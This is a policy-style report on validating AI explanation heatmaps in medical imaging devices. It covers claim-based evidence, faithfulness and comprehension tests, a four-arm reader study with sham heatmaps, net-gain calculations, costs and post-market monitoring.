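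MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants in one of the pilot's workshops suggested that the regulator endorse a template for written explainability statements. They also wanted manufacturers to test explanations carefully with users. A template would make products easier to compare, but a manufacturer could fill one in without testing its explanations.

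In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe the same choice for human oversight in general. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that staff have heard about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. An experiment can show whether staff detect wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap but may certify oversight that doesn't work. Experiments are expensive, and their results may not apply elsewhere. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using experiments where a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

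### Matching the evidence to the claim

The following scheme is this report's own synthesis, and no regulator has adopted it. It treats an explanation as a device function with its own intended purpose. The manufacturer would have to state who the explanation is for, what it shows, and which decision it should improve.

Naming the user matters because the AI Act mostly regulates the companies that make and deploy systems. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about software that predicts how long intensive care patients will need to stay. The person who needs the explanation is the coordinator who decides which patient can move to another ward, and the Act barely covers that person's needs.

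The evidence would then depend on the claim.

| Claim for the explanation | Technical tests | Comprehension | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps developers find faults | Planted shortcuts | Not needed if clinicians never see it | Not needed |
| Marks where the disease is | Overlap with radiologists' outlines | Clinicians read it as a location and not a reason | Reader study, if the claim is better detection |
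| Shows what influenced the result | Faithfulness, stability and planted shortcuts | Clinicians know what it can't show | Reader study showing that they don't accept more errors |
| Helps clinicians catch errors | Stability | Clinicians know when it should make them doubt the result | Reader study showing a net gain |

The bottom row doesn't require faithfulness. If showing similar past cases helps radiologists catch errors, patients benefit whether or not the model used those cases, as Hatherley and colleagues would argue. But the manufacturer couldn't describe the cases as the AI's reasons without separate evidence that the model used them.

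To test a claim about what influenced the result, the manufacturer would run the technical tests on the network it sells. It could replace the highlighted part of each X-ray with realistic normal tissue, do the same to an unhighlighted part of equal size, and compare the changes in the score. It could also check whether the heatmap changes after small shifts in exposure or position that don't affect the score.

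To test for shortcuts, the manufacturer would train a copy of the network on X-rays with a tag added to the pneumonia cases, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hand X-rays. It would then count how often the heatmap marks the tag for this copy and for a normal one. A marked tag is strong evidence that the network relies on it if the rates are 90% and 10%, but weak evidence if they are 90% and 60%. A manufacturer that reported only the 90% would hide how weak the evidence is in the second case.

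### What if the manufacturer claims nothing?

Under a scheme based on claims, a company can avoid validation by describing its heatmap too vaguely to test. The comprehension test can prevent this. The company would show clinicians the display without the manual and ask what the red patch means. If a substantial share believe it outlines the pneumonia, the company would have to prove that it does or change the display.

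Suppose 24 of 60 radiologists say the patch marks the pneumonia and 20 say it shows what the AI relied on. Both groups are too large to ignore, so the company would need evidence for both claims. The MDR's ban on misleading users gives regulators some basis for requiring that evidence. They would still have to choose what share of users triggers the requirement, and 10% seems a reasonable place to start.

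Clinicians should also answer questions with checkable answers, such as whether the score would have fallen if a particular area had been clear, or whether the absence of colour on the left lung means that it is healthy. The examiners would mark the answers against measurements of the network rather than against the manual, so the test could expose a false statement in the manual, which an ordinary usability test could not.

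### A reader study with a sham explanation

To measure utility, the manufacturer needs a reader study with four arms, meaning four conditions under which radiologists read the same cases.

| Arm | What the radiologist sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The X-ray only | How well radiologists do unaided |
| AI alone | The X-ray and the 87% | Compared with no AI, the effect of the AI's result |
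| AI with explanation | The same, plus the heatmap | Compared with AI alone, the effect of adding the heatmap |
| AI with sham explanation | The same, plus a heatmap that belongs to another patient | Compared with the real heatmap, whether its content matters |

The sham heatmap would come from another patient for whom the software gave the same diagnosis. It would look natural and usually cover a sensible part of the chest, but it would contain no information about the X-ray on the screen. If radiologists did equally well with real and sham heatmaps, any benefit would come from having a picture, perhaps because it made them look again. A reminder to look again might then work as well without misleading anyone.

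None of the published trials of explanations for clinicians described here included all four arms. The Michigan experiment, for instance, had no sham heatmaps.

Twelve radiologists would each read 200 X-rays, including 40 that the software gets wrong. These should be real errors, including both missed pneumonias and false alarms, and some should come from shortcuts. Each radiologist would read every case once in each arm, over four sessions several weeks apart, in an order that differs between radiologists. That gives 9,600 readings, including 480 of wrong results in each arm.

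The manufacturer would publish its analysis plan beforehand. It would report how often radiologists overruled the software when it was wrong and how often they overruled it when it was right. It would also report results separately for less experienced radiologists, who are the most likely to follow wrong advice.

### Does catching more errors make up for the false alarms?

Suppose that an AI is right 90% of the time, and that with an explanation radiologists correct 15 percentage points more of its errors but wrongly overrule 1 point more of its right answers. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 100 errors and gives 900 right answers, so the explanation adds 15 correct decisions but loses 9. The net gain is 6 correct decisions per 1,000 cases, far less than the 15 points suggest.

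In general, if the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, the explanation raises the share of errors caught by $g$, and it raises the share of right answers overruled by $h$, then

$$\text{net gain per 1,000 cases} = 1000\,\big[(1-p)\,g - p\,h\big]$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in the share of its correct answers that people wrongly override cancels out a nine-point rise in the share of its errors that they catch. If it is right 95% of the time, the same rise in wrongful overrides cancels out a 19-point rise in errors caught.

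| AI's accuracy | Extra errors caught per 1,000 | Right answers newly overruled per 1,000 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 8 | +22 |
| 90% | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| 95% | 7.5 | 9.5 | −2 |

An explanation that helps with a mediocre AI can therefore do harm with a good one. A manufacturer could make a useful heatmap harmful just by improving its classifier.

The 80% row also matches the reader study, where 40 of 200 results are wrong. The study needs that many errors to measure how often radiologists catch them. But a company that reported the study's overall accuracy would announce a gain of 22 per 1,000, when hospitals could expect 6. Regulators should require companies to recalculate the figures at the error rate expected in practice. Recalculation cannot correct for another possible effect of the high error rate, which is that it might make radiologists more suspicious than they would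 be at work.

Twelve readers would not be enough to prove such a small net gain. Suppose radiologists using the AI alone catch 40% of its errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its right answers, and the explanation raises those rates to 55% and 6%. If every reading counts as independent, the study would measure the gain in errors caught to within about 6 percentage points, enough to show that the gain is real, but the change in wrongful overrides only to within about 1.4 points. Over 900 right answers, that is an uncertainty of 13 decisions, more than twice the expected net gain.

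With both uncertainties combined, the net gain would be 6 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 20. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would take nearly six times as many readings, for example from about 70 radiologists. Comparing the same radiologists on the same cases could reduce the number of readings needed, while differences between radiologists could increase it.

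Ud Din and colleagues would also rate a study with 12 clinicians as having at least a moderate risk of bias. They apply that rating to any study with 10 to 19 evaluators, although they admit their cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. The 12-clinician study is best used to reject explanations that don't help radiologists catch errors or that do no better than a sham. A company that wants to advertise a net benefit should have to run the larger study.

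Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equal. A net gain of six correct decisions could mean ten fewer false alarms but four more missed pneumonias, which few patients would consider an improvement. The manufacturer should report missed cases and false alarms separately, and the regulator should decide in advance how many false alarms count as much as one missed case.

### Can small companies afford this?

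At two minutes a reading, the 12-reader study would take 320 hours of radiologists' time. A company that already needs a reader study for its classifier would pay for two of the four arms anyway. If radiologists cost €150 an hour, the other two would add about €24,000. The larger study would need only two arms, AI alone and AI with the explanation, but with 70 radiologists it would take over 900 hours and cost about €140,000.

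That is a serious expense for a small firm, and Langer and colleagues point out that the firm would also need people with experience of running user studies. But they also note that small businesses without a compliance department may hesitate to adopt AI if vague rules leave them unsure what the law requires. Under a claim-based scheme, a small company can reduce the cost by choosing a modest claim. Regulators could reduce it further by maintaining sets of X-rays with planted shortcuts for every company to use.

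Langer and colleagues also suggest basing requirements on reviews that pool many studies. That could work for questions about people, such as whether radiologists mistake heatmaps for outlines, but it would work less well for faithfulness, which can change when a company replaces its network.

### Can anyone test faithfulness without knowing the right answer?

There is no known correct heatmap for an ordinary X-ray, so a single faithfulness score would have no agreed meaning. Regulators can still require manufacturers to test specific claims. If a manufacturer claims that the model's score depends on the highlighted area, it can change that area and check whether the score changes as predicted. It can also plant a shortcut for the model to learn, which provides a known answer to check the heatmap against. Both tests are worth doing, but the manufacturer should limit its claim because a heatmap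 that passes them could still be wrong about a shortcut nobody thought of.

The utility test avoids the difficulty altogether. It needs only a confirmed diagnosis for each patient, which device law already expects manufacturers to have.

Companies could also tune an explanation to pass a test, or choose the version of the test that suits their method. The notified body should therefore pick the test settings and keep some planted shortcuts secret. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible. Setting thresholds before the results are known would prevent that.

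### What happens when the model changes?

After each update, regulators should require a repeat of only the tests that the change could affect. Repeating every test would be wasteful, but without any retesting, hospitals would be relying on evidence about a version they no longer use.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining the same network on new data | Technical tests, and the net gain recalculated for the new accuracy |
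| A new type of network or heatmap method | Technical tests and the 12-reader study |
| New colours, wording or layout | Comprehension test, and the reader study if clinicians' interpretation changes |

Once the software exists, the technical tests take few resources to run because they need no clinicians. According to VDE's summary, Article 13 already requires the instructions for use to cover changes the manufacturer has planned. The manufacturer could list the tests for each planned change in those instructions.

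### Would manufacturers just remove their explanations?

Some companies would drop an explanation to avoid testing it. That might do no harm with the pneumonia software, because radiologists can check its results by eye. It would be a loss if the explanation was useful, or if nobody could check the system's predictions by eye and the explanation was the only information that could lead a doctor to doubt one.

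Regulators can remove the incentive by requiring companies to report how often clinicians overrule a device when it is wrong, whether or not the device provides explanations. A company that removes its heatmap would still have to report the result for its AI alone. If that result were poor, the company would have to offer something else, such as a display of alternative diagnoses, or narrow the device's intended purpose. BS/AAMI 34971, a standard on AI in medical devices, already takes a similar approach. According to the MHRA's workshop report, it calls for a justification and suitable safeguards when a manufacturer can't make a system fully explainable.

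### What to do with untested explanations

Many devices already on sale have heatmaps that nobody has tested in these ways. The mildest response is a label beside the heatmap, such as "Not tested for whether it shows what the AI used. Do not use it to confirm the result." This would at least correct the impression that the highlighted patch is a second opinion. But Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog-breed classifiers suggests that warnings offer only weak protection.

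Switching untested heatmaps off by default would do more. The hospital's technical staff could still use them to look for shortcuts across hundreds of images, the use with the best record. Radiologists could turn the heatmaps on, and the software would record when they did.

Those records would not show whether the heatmap helps, because radiologists would probably turn it on for difficult cases, where everyone makes more mistakes. The hospital could test this by switching the heatmap on and off for randomly chosen weeks. It would also need to look for errors that the radiologist and the AI both made, which don't stand out in the log because nobody overrode the AI. A second radiologist could reread a random sample of the X-rays on which the first radiologist and the AI agreed. If 4% of these results are wrong, rereading 500 a month would turn up about 20 shared errors. A year of rereading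 would be enough to distinguish a 4% error rate without the heatmap from a 6% rate with it.

The UK pilot suggests that such checks are worth making. One of its projects monitored 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. According to MHRA, tiredness, time pressure, distraction and the clinicians' level of experience all contributed. A reader study in a quiet room would have missed most of these. The agency also found that hospitals and manufacturers make too little use of its existing systems for reporting problems, so regulators can't rely on complaints to reveal a misleading heatmap.

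A manufacturer should therefore build its software so that the explanation can be disabled without withdrawing the classifier. If monitoring showed that radiologists accepted more wrong results when the red patch was on the screen, the company could remove the patch the same day and keep showing the 87%.
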